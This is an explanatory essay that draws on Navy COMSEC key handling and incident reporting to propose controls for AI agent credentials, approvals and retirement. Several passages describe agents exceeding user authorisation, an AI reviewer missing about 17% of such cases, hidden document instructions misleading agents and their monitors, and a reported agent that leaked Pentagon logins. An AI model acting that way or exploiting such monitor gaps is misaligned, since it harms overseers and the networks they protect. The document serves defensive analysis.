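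One person approving an agent's commands doesn't provide two-person integrity. The agent proposes the work, as Microsoft's engineer did, and the person pastes or clicks, as the escort did. For a serious action, two people should be able to judge the command independently of the agent.

### Can a second AI be the second person?

A second AI could read every command in full, at any hour, and might understand code much better than an escort paid $18 an hour. It could do well on the Navy's test of whether the second person can detect a wrong procedure. But a second checker's value depends on whether it notices the faults that the first one missed.

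The chance that both checkers miss a fault is

P(both miss) = P(first misses) × P(second misses, given that the first missed).

Suppose a company tests its checkers on 1,000 faulty requests, and the first checker misses 100 of them. The table compares three possible partners for that checker. The numbers are invented.

| Second checker | Share of all faults it misses on its own | Faults it misses among the first checker's 100 | Share of all faults that get past both |
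|---|---|---|---|
| Equally good and independent | 10% | 10 | 1% |
| Equally good but very similar to the first | 10% | 80 | 8% |
| Weaker but independent | 30% | 30 | 3% |

The similar checker catches 90% of all faults when the company tests it alone, but the first checker has already caught most of these. The independent checker is a better partner, although its own score is much worse. To choose between them, the company should test each candidate on the faults that the first checker missed.

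Two copies of one model, with the same instructions, are likely to resemble the second row. Even different models may have more in common than their owners expect. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of hundreds of models. On one set of test questions, when two models both answered wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. More accurate models tended to make more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. The 60% is a different measure from the 80% in the example, and test questions aren't security reviews, but these findings are a good reason not to assume that two models will fail independently.

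An attacker can make the problem worse by hiding instructions in a document, which may mislead both the agent and a second AI that reads it. If the second AI saw only the user's original request and the agent's proposed command, it would have less information but would be harder for the attacker to reach.

Anthropic describes a similar system in *Claude Code auto mode* (2026). A second model reviews a programming agent's actions without seeing the agent's explanations, so the agent can't talk it into approving something. The reviewer missed about 17% of a small set of real cases in which agents had gone beyond what their users had authorised. It would be a useful filter for routine work, but that failure rate is high for an action that could disable a network's defences.

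Ordinary software may be a better partner for an AI in some cases. A program that blocks any payment above $5,000 can't take the payment's purpose into account, but clever wording won't get around the limit. Its mistakes are also likely to differ from a language model's.

Two humans aren't fully independent either. They may have had the same poor training, and a junior sailor may not want to challenge a chief. Nor can the armed forces assume that disloyal people are scattered at random, since a spy may recruit friends and relatives, as Walker did. If one person in 10,000 were a spy, two people chosen separately would both be spies only once in 100 million pairings, but that figure doesn't apply when one spy has recruited the other. Units could reduce this risk by changing pairs often and not letting people choose their partners.

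Unlike an AI, a second person can face discipline or prison for approving a theft. For the most serious actions, it therefore seems sensible to keep two people and add an AI as a third check. For less serious actions, one person and an independent AI might be enough, provided that someone has measured how often both fail together.

### Tired approvers and fast agents

A second approver can also fall into the habit of approving requests without reading them. If only one request in 1,000 is harmful, someone who approves everything will be right 99.9% of the time. Each refusal will probably lead to an argument with a colleague who wants to get on with the job.

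Anthropic gave a similar reason for automating some of its approvals. Users had been accepting 93% of its programming agent's requests for permission, which suggests that many of those requests didn't need a human decision. The users weren't necessarily careless, since most of the requests may have been harmless.

Second approvals would quickly add up on the Pentagon's own platform, GenAI.mil, where people used agents nearly 26,000 times a day in spring 2026. If 1% of those sessions included a grave action, and a second person spent five minutes reviewing each one, the reviews would take about 22 hours a day, or three people working eight-hour shifts. If every session included 20 steps, and someone spent 30 seconds approving each step, the approvals would take more than 4,300 hours a day and over 540 people. The 1% and the 20 steps are guesses, and the platform's agents mostly did routine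 office work, but the difference in staffing is a strong argument for requiring second approvals only for the few actions that deserve them.

An organisation can also check whether its approvers are still paying attention by occasionally inserting a fake request that would be harmful if real, such as one to open a firewall to an unknown address, and recording who approves it. Airport security does something similar by showing screeners images of weapons that aren't in the bag. The fake requests would have to vary, or approvers would learn to spot the tests and still miss a real attack.

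Speed is a harder problem. An agent defending a network might need to respond to an intrusion in seconds, and a second person may take several minutes just to read the request. Two people could agree in advance on a short list of emergency actions the agent could take on its own, such as disconnecting an infected computer. They should be cautious even about these, because an attacker who could trick the agent into detecting infections that don't exist might get it to disconnect half the computers at headquarters.

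The Navy's rules on opening a safe are a useful model for unplanned emergencies. A commanding officer can order someone to open it without the usual combination holders, but at least two people must be present. Whoever opens it must report this to the person in charge of the safe, and those responsible for its contents must count them immediately and change the combinations as soon as possible. An agent's emergency permissions could work similarly. Two people would grant them, the permissions would expire within the hour, and someone who had not been involved would then review everything the agent did with them.

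## When is a key replaced, and how is it destroyed?

The US Navy replaces most keys on a fixed schedule, often daily, and normally gives users 12 hours to destroy an old one. It can also replace a key early if an enemy may have it. When a Navy surveillance plane landed in China in 2001 with keys aboard, replacing keys quickly largely made up for incomplete destruction. An AI agent's credential can expire much sooner than most keys, but an agent can do a lot of harm in an hour, and a ship at sea may be unable to renew a token every hour.

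### Reserve, effective and superseded keys

A key is always in one of three states. Stations hold a reserve key for future use, may use an effective key now, and must destroy a superseded key. Most reserve keys have a start date, but some belong to a contingency plan and take effect only when ordered.

The cryptoperiod usually applies to one segment of a key tape. On 12 March, a ship with a daily tape may use only that day's segment. The segment for 11 March has expired, and the April edition is in reserve. According to *EKMS-1E*, US tapes have cryptoperiods of a day, a week, a month, three months, six months or a year. Some keys last for one mission of up to 24 hours, and a few have no prescribed period.

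A stolen daily key exposes one day of a net's traffic, while a stolen monthly key can expose up to 31 days. Changing keys more often requires more deliveries and creates more chances for a station to miss a change, although over-the-air rekeying makes frequent changes easier.

Keys leave service in three ways:

| Supersession | What ends the key's use | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Regular | A date set in advance | A monthly edition ends on the first day of the next month |
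| Irregular | Use, or an order with no date set in advance | An operator uses a page of a one-time pad |
| Emergency | An unplanned order, usually after a compromise | The controlling authority withdraws an edition halfway through the month |

An emergency change usually affects later editions too. If the controlling authority withdraws the April edition on 10 April, stations might start the May edition early and then need a replacement for May. The Navy sends accounts a monthly status report, but treats it only as a guide and tells managers to check for newer information before they issue or destroy a key. A manager who relied on an outdated report could destroy a key that the ship still needed.

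### Twelve hours to destroy an old key

Because a superseded key can still decrypt recorded traffic, the Navy wants it destroyed quickly and treats a missed deadline as a COMSEC incident.

| Situation | Normal deadline |
|---|---|
| A user has the key | 12 hours after the cryptoperiod ends |
| The key is still in the account manager's safe | Five days after the end of the month |
| The office is closed for a holiday of more than 72 hours | The next duty day |
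| The key is aboard an aircraft | As soon as practicable after the flight |
| The key may be needed to read late messages on certain off-line systems | 72 hours after supersession |
| The controlling authority withdraws a user's key in an emergency | 12 hours after the notice arrives |

The 12-hour rule doesn't always apply, because the Navy treats a canister of key tape as sealed even after someone has started using it. If a ship doesn't need its tape for a week, that week's old segments can stay in the canister until an operator pulls out a current segment or the whole edition expires.

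Tape also makes it awkward to withdraw a future segment, since the operator can't reach it without removing the ones before it. The Navy puts the canister in a zip-lock bag with the withdrawal message, or attaches the message with a rubber band, so that nobody uses the withdrawn segment by mistake.

Two cleared people must destroy a physical key. They can burn paper keys to white ash, pulp them or put them through an approved cross-cut shredder. Key tape contains polyester, so they normally have to burn it or use an NSA-approved disintegrator. They also check that the tape's canister is empty and punch holes in both sides. Dropping a key into a burn bag doesn't count as destroying it. A ship's crew that can't use the usual methods may shred key tape and scatter the pieces in the ship's wake, at least 12 nautical miles from land.

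Operators can delete an electronic key from a fill device or "zeroize" the device, which clears its memory. Two people confirm that the keys are gone before signing the monthly destruction report, and someone checks the device's audit trail. On the account's workstation, one manager can delete a key without a witness because the software records who did it. Like inventories, this record covers only known copies.

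If the manager restores a failed workstation from a backup, every key deleted since that backup reappears, and the manager has to destroy them all again.

### The EP-3E landing in China

In an emergency, a crew may not have time to destroy everything. The Navy's 2017 rules tell units with too few people or machines to destroy superseded and effective keys first, then manuals and cipher equipment, and most future keys last. This order makes sense because the controlling authority can cancel a future key before anyone uses it, but can't take back messages that an enemy has already recorded.

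On 1 April 2001, a Chinese fighter hit a Navy EP-3E that was collecting Chinese radio and radar signals over the South China Sea with 24 people aboard. The EP-3E rolled almost upside down and fell more than 8,000 feet before the pilot regained partial control. It landed on the Chinese island of Hainan 29 minutes after the collision, and the crew stayed aboard for roughly another 25 minutes.

The most detailed public account is the U.S. Navy and NSA's *10th Anniversary Edition EP 3 Damage Assessment*, a top secret review from July 2001. The Intercept published it with *Snowden Documents Reveal Scope of Secrets Exposed to China* (2017).

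The crew threw an estimated 95% of the keys and codebooks out of the aircraft, along with three of the four fill devices. The reviewers thought China was very unlikely to find these on the seabed. Sixteen keys and codebooks were still aboard when the plane landed. The crew tore the paper by hand and scattered it around the cabin. US experts later showed that they could piece together tape torn this way, and China kept some of the scraps. The crew cleared the keys from all 16 cipher devices left on the plane.

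The reviewers concluded that the crew had enough time to throw out everything sensitive. But only one of the 24 had taken part in a destruction drill in flight, and eight had received no training in destruction. The plane had no shredder. Crew members attacked equipment with a blunt fire axe and the metal box that held the keys. The box burst open, and they lost time picking up its contents.

The plane also carried nearly a month of keys and codebook pages that it didn't need, because they weren't due to take effect until well after the flight. The squadron owned electronic fill devices that could have held the necessary keys and erased them quickly, but it had left the devices behind.

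Another Navy investigation found no fault with the crew's performance but recommended regular destruction drills, CBS News reported. The inquiry by the U.S. Navy and NSA called the crew's overall handling of classified material "poor", but mainly blamed inadequate training. Both inquiries wanted more practice, so they may have disagreed more about how much to expect from people who had just survived a collision than about what went wrong.

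Replacing the keys went much better. NSA staff contacted colleagues in Okinawa to find out what was aboard, and the controlling authorities were instructed by message the same day to replace every affected key. Where possible, they sent new keys over the air. Within 15 hours of the landing, they had replaced all the keys except a worldwide key for the Global Positioning System (GPS).

Replacing the GPS key took 11 days because it had 250,000 users, some in other countries, and nobody had replaced it worldwide before. Receivers used it to check that GPS data was genuine, so China might have been able to mislead them with false signals. The reviewers found no sign that this happened. The change might have taken longer if US Space Command had not already learned from operations in Europe to place the next editions of the key near users in advance.

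The new keys couldn't protect messages sent on 31 March and 1 April. China could have read those only if it had recorded the traffic and reconstructed the torn tape. It was a weekend, and the messages at risk were mostly tactical reports that soon lost their value. The reviewers rated the damage to US communications security as low. The NSA was partly judging its own system, but the rating seems reasonable given how few keys remained and how quickly most of them changed.

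The intelligence material was a bigger loss. China still gathered "a large amount of material" from the plane, according to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *EP-3 Collision, Crew Detainment, Release, and Homecoming*. A crew member who expected the plane to come down in the sea had stowed a laptop undamaged in the galley. It held software for analysing intercepted signals, including Chinese ones, and nobody could cancel that software from Washington. The reviewers rated the damage to tactical intelligence methods as medium. They contrasted COMSEC, which is based on the assumption that an enemy will eventually capture equipment, with the handling of intelligence material, which relied on the hope that crews would destroy it in time.

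### How much can a thief do with an agent's credential?

A simple calculation, which is not taken from official guidance, shows how much a credential's lifetime matters.

Suppose a credential lasts for a time L, and a thief steals it at a random moment. The time left, R, is equally likely to be anything from zero to L, so it averages L/2. The owner takes a time D to detect the theft and revoke the credential. If the thief performs r actions a second, the number of harmful actions is

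A = r × min(R, D).

If the owner's reaction time D is longer than L, the credential expires first and the average is rL/2. If D is shorter, the average is r(D − D²/2L). The table applies these formulas to a key that lasts 30 days and a token that lasts one hour, at one action a second.

| Time to detect and revoke | Average harmful actions with a 30-day key | Average harmful actions with a one-hour token |
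|---|---|---|
| Longer than the credential lasts | 1,296,000 | 1,800 |
| One day | 84,960 | 1,800 |
| Ten minutes | 600 | 550 |

A short key lifetime adds little if the owner reliably catches thefts within ten minutes. It helps much more when nobody notices the theft, because the key still expires on schedule. The Walker ring, for example, went unnoticed for 17 years.

In some cases, the average also understates how long a thief can use stolen tokens. A thief who can read an agent's log may copy each token as soon as the agent receives it and have nearly the full hour, or 3,600 actions, to use it. A thief who stays on the agent's computer can take the next token too. If the thief steals the long-lived key that the agent uses to request tokens, the thief can keep requesting them for as long as that key is valid.

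NIST points out that organisations commonly use short-lived agents without always realising that their credentials should be short-lived too. But time alone is a poor limit for software, because software acts so quickly. An agent that performs 100 actions a second could perform 180,000 in the half hour left on an average stolen token, whereas a soldier with a stolen password would struggle to perform 1,800 in the same time.

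A credential should therefore have a limit on actions as well as an expiry time. With a limit of N actions, the harm becomes

A = min(N, r × min(R, D)).

If looking up generator parts takes about 12 reads, the captain's agent could receive a token that expires after 20 reads or ten minutes, whichever comes first. A thief who stole the token could then make at most 20 reads, however fast they worked. The Navy similarly retires pages of a one-time pad once they have been used, whatever the date.

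A limit on the number of actions is harder to enforce than an expiry time because someone has to keep count. If five databases accept a token limited to 20 reads and each keeps its own count, a thief can make 100 reads. A shared counter would prevent this, but every database would have to contact it before answering. Payments need a limit on the total amount, because a single payment can empty an account.

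The limit will sometimes stop a legitimate agent mid-task, but it also gives the owner a useful warning. If an agent that normally makes 12 reads reaches its limit of 20, either the job has changed or someone else is using the token.

### Why some tokens can't be recalled

The formula assumes that the owner can revoke a stolen credential. This often isn't possible with tokens, because many contain everything a service needs to check them. A JSON Web Token, a common format, can contain the agent's permissions, an expiry time and the issuer's signature. The parts database can verify the signature with the issuer's public key, without contacting the issuer.

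This makes checking fast, and the database can keep working when the identity provider is down. But if the theft of a token valid until 10:00 is discovered at 09:03, the provider can't revoke the token. Deleting the provider's record of it has no effect, because the database doesn't check that record.

Each way around this gives up some of the convenience. The database can check each token with the provider before accepting it, which is called introspection in OAuth. Every request then takes longer, and work stops if the provider fails. Alternatively, the provider can send services a list of cancelled tokens, but a service without the latest list will still accept a stolen token.

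The provider can also replace its signing key and tell every service to reject the old one. This cancels the stolen token along with everyone else's. If 1,000 agents were working, the 999 whose tokens weren't stolen would need new ones too. An emergency key change on a large radio net has the same drawback, and the GPS key shows that a change can take a long time when users are spread around the world.

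A token that expires in a few minutes is probably good enough for routine reading. For payments, firewall changes or creating new credentials, the service should check the token with the provider each time, even if this slows the agent.

### What to erase when an agent retires

An expired token is much less dangerous than an expired military key, because it grants no access if every service checks the expiry date. The main danger comes from other secrets that still work after the agent's job ends, including fixed API keys, private keys with valid certificates, keys to encrypted files, and refresh tokens, which let a program get new access tokens without another login.

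A sensible order for retiring an agent would be:

1. Stop the agent and any helpers it has created.
2. Revoke its certificate, refresh tokens and API keys, and remove its permissions from each service.
3. Try the old credentials and confirm that the services refuse them.
4. Erase the private key from the signing hardware, and delete any secrets from configuration files and logs.
5. Find the backups and saved copies of the agent, and remove the secrets from those too.

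Revocation comes before erasure because deleting the owner's copy doesn't affect a stolen one. The test in step 3 has no real equivalent for a paper key, since two sailors who watch a tape burn can't check whether a photograph of it still works.

Step 5 is easy to forget. Like the Navy's restored workstation, a retired agent recovered from a backup may still have all its old secrets. If nobody revoked them, the agent could start working again.

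The agent may also have kept conversations, summaries and search results that remain sensitive after its credentials stop working. Like the data on the EP-3E's laptops, and unlike its keys, this information can't be cancelled once someone else has read it. If it is kept encrypted, the owner can make every copy unreadable, including those in backups, by erasing one key. The EP-3E reviewers suggested encrypting laptops for much the same reason. If someone has used the conversations to train another model, though, deleting them won't reliably remove any password they contained from that model, so the owner should change the password.

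The Navy can order a unit to keep a superseded key that is part of an investigation, and investigators may likewise need an agent's logs. The owner should remove working secrets from the logs and keep the rest. The owner should also re-encrypt any archive that depends on the agent's key before erasing the key.

### Ships and field units without a connection

Hourly tokens issued by a server ashore won't work on a ship that loses contact for 14 days. Each agent aboard would need 336 tokens in that time, but its last one would expire within an hour of losing the link. The agents would then stop, possibly when a small crew needed them most.

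The Navy avoids this problem with cipher keys by giving units future editions to hold in reserve. Accounts typically hold two to six months of physical keys, and three months is standard. Some units may hold seven months for extended operations. An account whose reserve falls below two months must ask for more. However, an enemy who captures a ship may get months of future keys as well as the current one, so the controlling authorities have more keys to replace.

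An agent could also carry a reserve of 336 tokens that each work for a different hour. If the agent keeps them all in one file, they are no safer than one token that lasts 14 days, because a thief who copies the file at a random moment gets an average of seven days of access either way. The reserve helps only if secure hardware holds each token until its hour arrives and nobody can move the hardware's clock forward.

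A small identity provider aboard the ship would probably be better. It could issue hourly tokens for the ship's own systems, and the crew could cut off a misbehaving agent without waiting for help from shore. A key management workstation that can generate keys during an outage serves a similar purpose. Systems ashore would grant little or no access to holders of the ship's tokens, so capturing the ship wouldn't open the rest of the network.

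The ship's provider would need a signing key that lasts the whole voyage. Like other signing keys, it belongs in secure hardware, and it should expire a little after the ship expects to regain contact. For a 14-day patrol, 21 days might be reasonable. If the ship were lost, headquarters could tell all connected units to stop trusting that one provider. Other disconnected units wouldn't get the message, so the key's expiry date would be their only protection.

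Warnings about an agent reach a ship just as slowly. If headquarters discovers a dangerous fault in an agent on day 2 but can't reach the ship until day 14, the agent, at one action a second, could perform more than a million actions before the warning arrives. A limit on the number of actions is especially useful because the ship's own systems can count them without a connection.

The ship also needs a rule for credentials that expire before contact returns. The Navy allows short grace periods for some keys, such as up to 12 hours for GPS receivers. A grace period for agents would help a thief as much as the crew, so it should probably cover only reading and essential work aboard. Two people on the ship could approve anything more serious.

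If an enemy is about to board, the crew should be able to erase the provider's signing key and the keys to the agents' stored data within seconds, which would take practice. The order of destruction also matters. When the EP-3E's crew destroyed their radio equipment, they lost contact with their own side until after they landed. A ship should keep one secure link working until it has told headquarters which credentials are aboard and which it has erased. The Navy considers such a report second in importance only to the destruction itself, because the people ashore need it to decide what to replace.

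## What happens when a key may have been compromised?

A US Navy unit that suspects it has lost control of a key must report this within one to three days, depending mainly on when the key takes effect. An outside authority then decides whether to treat the key as compromised, often without proof that an enemy has it. AI agents' credentials need a similar process. In October 2026 WIRED reported that a contractor's AI agent had apparently sent Pentagon logins to an outside website, and its sources said the contractor's employer, Accenture, didn't tell the government at first. Accenture says the allegations have no merit.

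### Three kinds of incident

The NSA set up the national system for reporting COMSEC incidents and runs its database. *EKMS-1E* defines an "incident" as any event that might have endangered COMSEC material, even if it turns out to be harmless. If investigators conclude that the event did endanger the material, they call it an "insecurity". So a unit doesn't need to know that harm occurred before it reports an incident.

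A cryptographic incident usually means someone used a key or cipher machine wrongly. An operator might transmit with an expired key, extend a cryptoperiod without permission, or send plain text because a machine failed. Loading the same modern key into two devices or finding a virus on a key management workstation also counts.

Personnel incidents include spying, defection and the capture of someone who has access to keys. They also include disclosing a PIN or password that could let an unauthorised person use a secure device, and deliberately falsifying COMSEC records.

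A physical incident is a loss of control over the material itself, such as a missing key tape, an unauthorised photograph, a package with a torn inner wrapper, or a lapse in the two-person rule. Missing paperwork can also count as an incident. So does failing to review a device's audit records at least every six months, even if the records would have shown nothing wrong.

One event can belong to several categories. If an operator photographs a key list for a foreign government, the photograph is a physical incident and the spying is a personnel incident.

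### Lesser lapses

The Navy calls less serious mistakes "practices dangerous to security". Units must document them within 72 hours, but most are reported no higher than the commanding officer. Examples include leaving a signature off an accounting report and failing to change certain passwords every 90 days. A few, such as changing a workstation's password-lockout settings without permission, must be reported outside the command, though not to the NSA.

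Small details can determine how far a report goes. A torn outer wrapper counts as just a lapse if the inner one is intact. Destroying a paper key late is an incident, but destroying an electronic one late is usually a lapse, unless the key belongs to NATO. It is also a lapse if a cipher device unexpectedly erases its own keys and there are no other signs of tampering.

This spares the NSA a large number of trivial reports, but it could hide a pattern. If 12 ships each had one unexplained erasure, each commanding officer would know about one event, and perhaps nobody would know about all 12.

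### The first report

The deadline for reporting an incident runs from its discovery.

| Deadline | What the incident involves |
|---|---|
| 24 hours | A key in use or due to take effect within 15 days; spying, theft, tampering or unauthorised copying; nuclear command and control material |
| 48 hours | A key due to take effect later; a reserve, contingency or superseded key |
| 72 hours | Anything else |

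A unit can't wait to finish its own inquiry before reporting an incident. If an ordinary message might tip off a suspect, the unit must contact the NSA or the Navy's central COMSEC office by another secure route. Whoever discovers the incident reports it, even if another unit caused it. For example, a ship that receives a badly packed key reports the sender's mistake.

The first report identifies the key, describes what happened and what the unit has done about it, and names a contact. The other details required depend on the type of incident. If a key went overboard, the unit gives the position, the depth of the water and whether foreign ships were nearby. If operators used an expired key, the unit estimates how long they used it and how much traffic was involved. Later "amplifying" reports can add or correct facts. The reports are classified at least confidential, presumably because they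 would show an enemy which keys might be worth looking for.

The manual's sample report comes from an invented ship, USS *Shellback*. A spot check finds that one of two people on radio watch has left, and that the safe is shut but not properly locked. According to the log and both people's statements, one person was alone with access to the safe for about ten minutes. A full count finds nothing missing, and only the current segment of a secret key tape is out of its canister. The ship still has to report the incident, which is sensible because ten minutes is long enough to photograph the segment.

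During a fast-moving deployment, a unit can send a shorter report if it doesn't suspect spying. In combat, it must tell the controlling authority about a lost key immediately, by the fastest means available. It doesn't have to file an incident report if the key is due for replacement within 48 hours and nobody suspects spying.

### Who decides whether a key is compromised

The NSA evaluates all cryptographic and personnel incidents, along with physical incidents that involve tampering, GPS keys or material for foreign users. The controlling authority usually evaluates other physical incidents involving its own traditional keys, and has ten working days to send its assessment. If a Navy controlling authority caused the incident, the report goes to the Navy's central COMSEC office for action. A separate headquarters, often the fleet's, can order a final report from the unit and formally close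 the case.

An outside judge is useful partly because the unit has a reason to avoid a finding of compromise, which would embarrass it and create work for every other station on the net. The unit also knows less than the controlling authority about who else holds the key and what traffic it protects. The NSA can compare reports from all the services, so it may recognise a pattern where a single ship would see only an accident.

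The disadvantage is delay, since a daily key would expire long before a ten-day assessment was complete. Authorities can act much faster, though, as they did after the EP-3E landing.

The evaluator must choose between "compromise" and "no compromise" on the preponderance of the evidence, meaning whichever is more likely. The Navy acknowledges that this is often subjective, even for experienced evaluators who have all the facts. It therefore gives guidance for common cases:

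- A lost key counts as compromised. So does a key that someone later finds, if nobody can be sure it was secure in the meantime.
- If an unauthorised person had the ability and opportunity to learn the key's details, it counts as compromised. If an authorised person was watching the visitor, it doesn't.
- If someone with access to keys is absent without permission, their keys don't count as compromised unless there is evidence of theft, loss or defection. The unit must count everything that person could have reached.

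The guidance on lost keys is stricter than the general standard. Many lost keys have probably gone through a shredder without a record, so an enemy may well not have them. But replacing a key can be worthwhile even when a compromise is unlikely. If p is the chance that an enemy has the key, H is the harm this would cause and C is the cost of a replacement, then replacing it makes sense when

p × H > C.

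If replacing a key takes $20,000 worth of work and an enemy who could read the net would cause $10 million of harm, replacement is worthwhile when the chance of compromise is above 0.2%. These figures are invented, and the manual has no such formula, but they illustrate why waiting for proof would usually be a mistake.

The guidance on absent personnel looks weaker. If a deserter had photographed every key in the safe, none would be missing, and the count would support a finding of no compromise.

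### Replacing the key and the Compromised Key List

If the controlling authority finds a compromise, it assesses the damage and can order an emergency replacement. When replacement isn't practical, it may permit "precautionary use", in which stations keep using a suspect key because the operation can't wait for a new one. Users of the worldwide GPS key were in roughly this position after the EP-3E landing.

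The NSA keeps a Compromised Key List for modern keys. The command authority sends the NSA the key's identifying number by the fastest secure means available, and the NSA adds it to the list. Unlike a shared traditional key, a modern key should be in only one device, so it can be rejected without affecting other devices' keys.

This is probably one reason loading one modern key into two devices is an incident. Listing its number would affect both devices, and nobody could tell from the number which one had sent a message.

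The list works much like a list of cancelled tokens, and is presumably just as unreliable for equipment with an old copy.

### Why the Navy limits punishment for reporting

The Navy tells commanders not to discipline people for reporting an incident unless their "willful or gross neglect" caused it. Often, the person who made the mistake is the only one who knows about it. An operator who finds last week's key tape in a drawer could shred it and sign the destruction record, so the Navy needs that operator to believe that reporting the mistake is safer than hiding it.

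Reports on most incidents give people's duty positions and clearances but not their names. Names are required only for personnel incidents. Covering up a mistake can be much worse than making it, because falsifying a COMSEC record is itself a personnel incident.

The protection is limited because the wording is "should not" and someone still has to decide which mistakes amount to gross neglect. An officer might also worry about a poor performance review, which isn't formal discipline. There don't seem to be public figures on whether the rule leads to more reports, but the reasoning behind it is persuasive, since an unreported compromise does more damage the longer it lasts.

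### The Accenture case

On 29 October 2026, WIRED described an incident from earlier that year on NIPRNet, the Pentagon's unclassified, internet-connected network. Unnamed sources told the magazine that an Accenture contractor had connected a system used by several intelligence agencies to a personal account for Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. The system holds controlled unclassified information (CUI), which is sensitive enough that officials must review it before release.

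The contractor reportedly gave the agent their own login so that it could write code and start cloud servers. According to Bot Mutiny's *Accenture Contractor Allegedly Linked Pentagon System to Personal Claude Code Account* (2026), a summary of WIRED's article, this gave the agent administrator access and let it bypass the normal login security controls. The agent also needed the internet for its work, and while online it appears to have sent the contractor's login, other passwords and a map of NIPRNet to an outside website.

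WIRED didn't name the site, but NIST had reportedly flagged it as high risk. A flaw in the site could let hackers secretly give instructions to a programming agent and steal credentials. The agent ran for two months before anyone identified it and patched the vulnerability.

WIRED's sources said Accenture didn't initially report the breach to the government. Its staff didn't at first consider the matter serious or urgent, according to 凤凰网's *美媒曝五角大楼安全事故* (2026), a Chinese summary of WIRED's article. Accenture told WIRED that the allegations "were thoroughly and independently investigated and found to be without merit" and that it had met its legal and contractual obligations. It didn't say who had investigated, and it didn't dispute that some kind of incident had occurred. The Defense Department declined to comment on its networks.

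There is no public evidence that anyone misused the data or reached a classified network. A source told WIRED that it wasn't clear whether the outside site had kept the information. No further findings seem to have become public by early December.

The unclassified network could still be a route to more sensitive ones. Jake Williams, a former NSA hacker, told WIRED that pieces of CUI can reveal classified information when someone combines them. Experts also said that developers test some tools on NIPRNet before installing them on isolated classified networks, so an attacker with the stolen login could hide a backdoor in one. Williams warned that automated code checks might miss it. WIRED didn't report that anyone had planted such a backdoor.

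### How COMSEC rules would handle the same facts

COMSEC rules don't cover an ordinary login, so the comparison is only an exercise, and it assumes that WIRED's sources are right.

| Question | Likely answer if the login were a military key |
|---|---|
| Which category? | Personnel, because the contractor disclosed a login; physical, because copies left the system; perhaps cryptographic, because the contractor used an unapproved tool |
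| What deadline? | 24 hours after discovery, because the login was in use |
| Who decides? | The NSA, because it evaluates personnel and cryptographic incidents |
| Was there a compromise? | Yes, because nobody could be sure that the copies were secure |
| What needs replacing? | The login, every password that left the system, and any credential the agent could read or create |

The biggest difference is who judges the event and when. Accenture relies on an investigation that it calls independent and that may have been good. Under COMSEC rules, the company would have had to report the event before it knew the investigation's outcome, and the NSA would have reached its own conclusion. Even if staff thought the matter wasn't urgent, they would have had 24 hours to report it.

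In Accenture's statement, "without merit" could mean that the agent never sent the credentials, or that it did but the company broke no rule. The COMSEC approach would also separate these two possibilities, since only the first would be a good reason to leave the passwords unchanged.

Anyone who had already copied the passwords could still log in after the vulnerability was patched, until someone changed them. Changing the passwords wouldn't be enough either, because an intruder with an administrator's login could have created new accounts that would keep working. Someone would need to check every account and cloud server created in those two months, and review the code the agent saved.

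The network map is harder to deal with because the department can't revoke it, and rearranging a large network to make the map useless would be extremely expensive. Like the intelligence software on the EP-3E, the map would probably remain useful to whoever had it.

### The 72-hour rule for contractors

WIRED reported that federal contractors must report cybersecurity incidents within 72 hours of discovering them, but the June 2026 document it cited is only a proposal, according to Starks (2026), *Major rules for federal contractors handling sensitive data*. The proposed rule would cover contractors across the government who handle CUI, and it could become final as early as the end of 2026. The Defense Department already has its own rules on the subject, so any duty Accenture had would have come from those. A Taiwanese news report, 商傳媒's *埃森哲承包商涉國防部資安漏洞 個人AI工具傳敏感資料* (2026), noted that it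 isn't publicly established whether those rules applied here or whether Accenture broke them.

An earlier draft of the government-wide rule was closer to COMSEC practice, and in one respect stricter. It gave only eight hours to report an incident, and it covered suspected incidents too. Industry groups objected, and some still consider 72 hours too short. The Aerospace Industries Association asked for 30 days. An industry source told Starks that the 72-hour figure was mainly a policy decision and didn't come from a study of what works best.

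Excluding suspected incidents from the reporting requirement probably matters more than the longer deadline. A company that must report only unauthorised access can spend weeks deciding whether any took place. If an agent sent a password to an outside site, the company might argue that nobody had used it. A Navy unit must report a missing key whether or not anyone has used it.

The proposal would allow supplemental reports, according to *RFO Rulemaking Gives Contractors a Second Opportunity to Comment* (2026), a guide to the rule by the law firm Greenberg Traurig. This is one good feature it does share with the Navy's system. A contractor could send a short first report and correct it later, which weakens the case for waiting 30 days.

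Contractors also have less protection than sailors. Matt Triner, the founder of an IT consulting firm, told WIRED that companies can lose government contracts when they disclose incidents, although he thought this one would clearly need to be reported. Lawyers expect the new rule to expose companies with poor security to penalties under the False Claims Act, which punishes fraud against the government. A Navy-style rule could promise not to penalise a company for the report itself, while leaving it liable for gross neglect or concealment. This rule would be harder to apply to a company than to a radio operator, because officials choosing a contractor can hold an incident against it without saying so.

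A shorter reporting deadline would have made little difference in the Accenture case. If the agent ran for 60 days before anyone discovered it, a 72-hour deadline would have required a report by day 63, and a 24-hour deadline by day 61. Discovering the agent on its first day would have helped far more.

*Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026) describes a bill that would direct the defense secretary to create new reporting requirements for large AI contractors. Rules for AI suppliers wouldn't necessarily cover a consulting firm's employee who connects a personal agent, so the Defense Department would still need a rule for whoever is responsible for the credential.

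### What an agent incident report should contain

The Navy's reporting form could be adapted for an agent without many changes. The right-hand column below is a proposal, not an official form.

| Part of the report | For a military key | For an agent's credential |
|---|---|---|
| Material | Short title, edition and number | Registry entry, permissions, expiry time, and any other secrets the agent could read |
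| People | Duty positions and clearances | Roles of the sponsor, the user and whoever approved the permissions |
| Circumstances | Events leading to the discovery | The same, plus the last time the credential was known to be safe |
| Equipment | Type of cipher machine and how it was operating | Model version, instructions, connected tools and outside services |
| Exposure | Time involved and amount of traffic | Actions taken, data sent outside, and any gaps in the logs |
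| Further access | No direct equivalent | Accounts, helper agents and credentials that the agent created |
| Corrective action | Steps taken to limit the damage | Credentials revoked, and whether services refused them in a test |

The "further access" row is essential because, unlike a stolen cipher key, an agent with administrator access can leave new accounts behind.

A report of a possible compromise should identify the credential by its registry number and never include the secret, because including it would put a copy in every recipient's mailbox.

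Evidence can disappear if an agent runs for only a few minutes. The Navy tells units that suspect tampering to seal the equipment and leave it alone until the NSA sends instructions. Similarly, software could save a copy of the agent's instructions, memory and recent inputs before shutting it down. This copy may contain secrets that still work, so it needs at least as much protection as the agent had.

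The Navy also warns units not to alert whoever planted a listening device. Revoking a stolen credential alerts the thief, but leaving it active could let the thief do much more damage, so the default should be to revoke it immediately. Counterintelligence officers might sometimes want to watch the thief instead, in which case they could first restrict the credential to harmless data.

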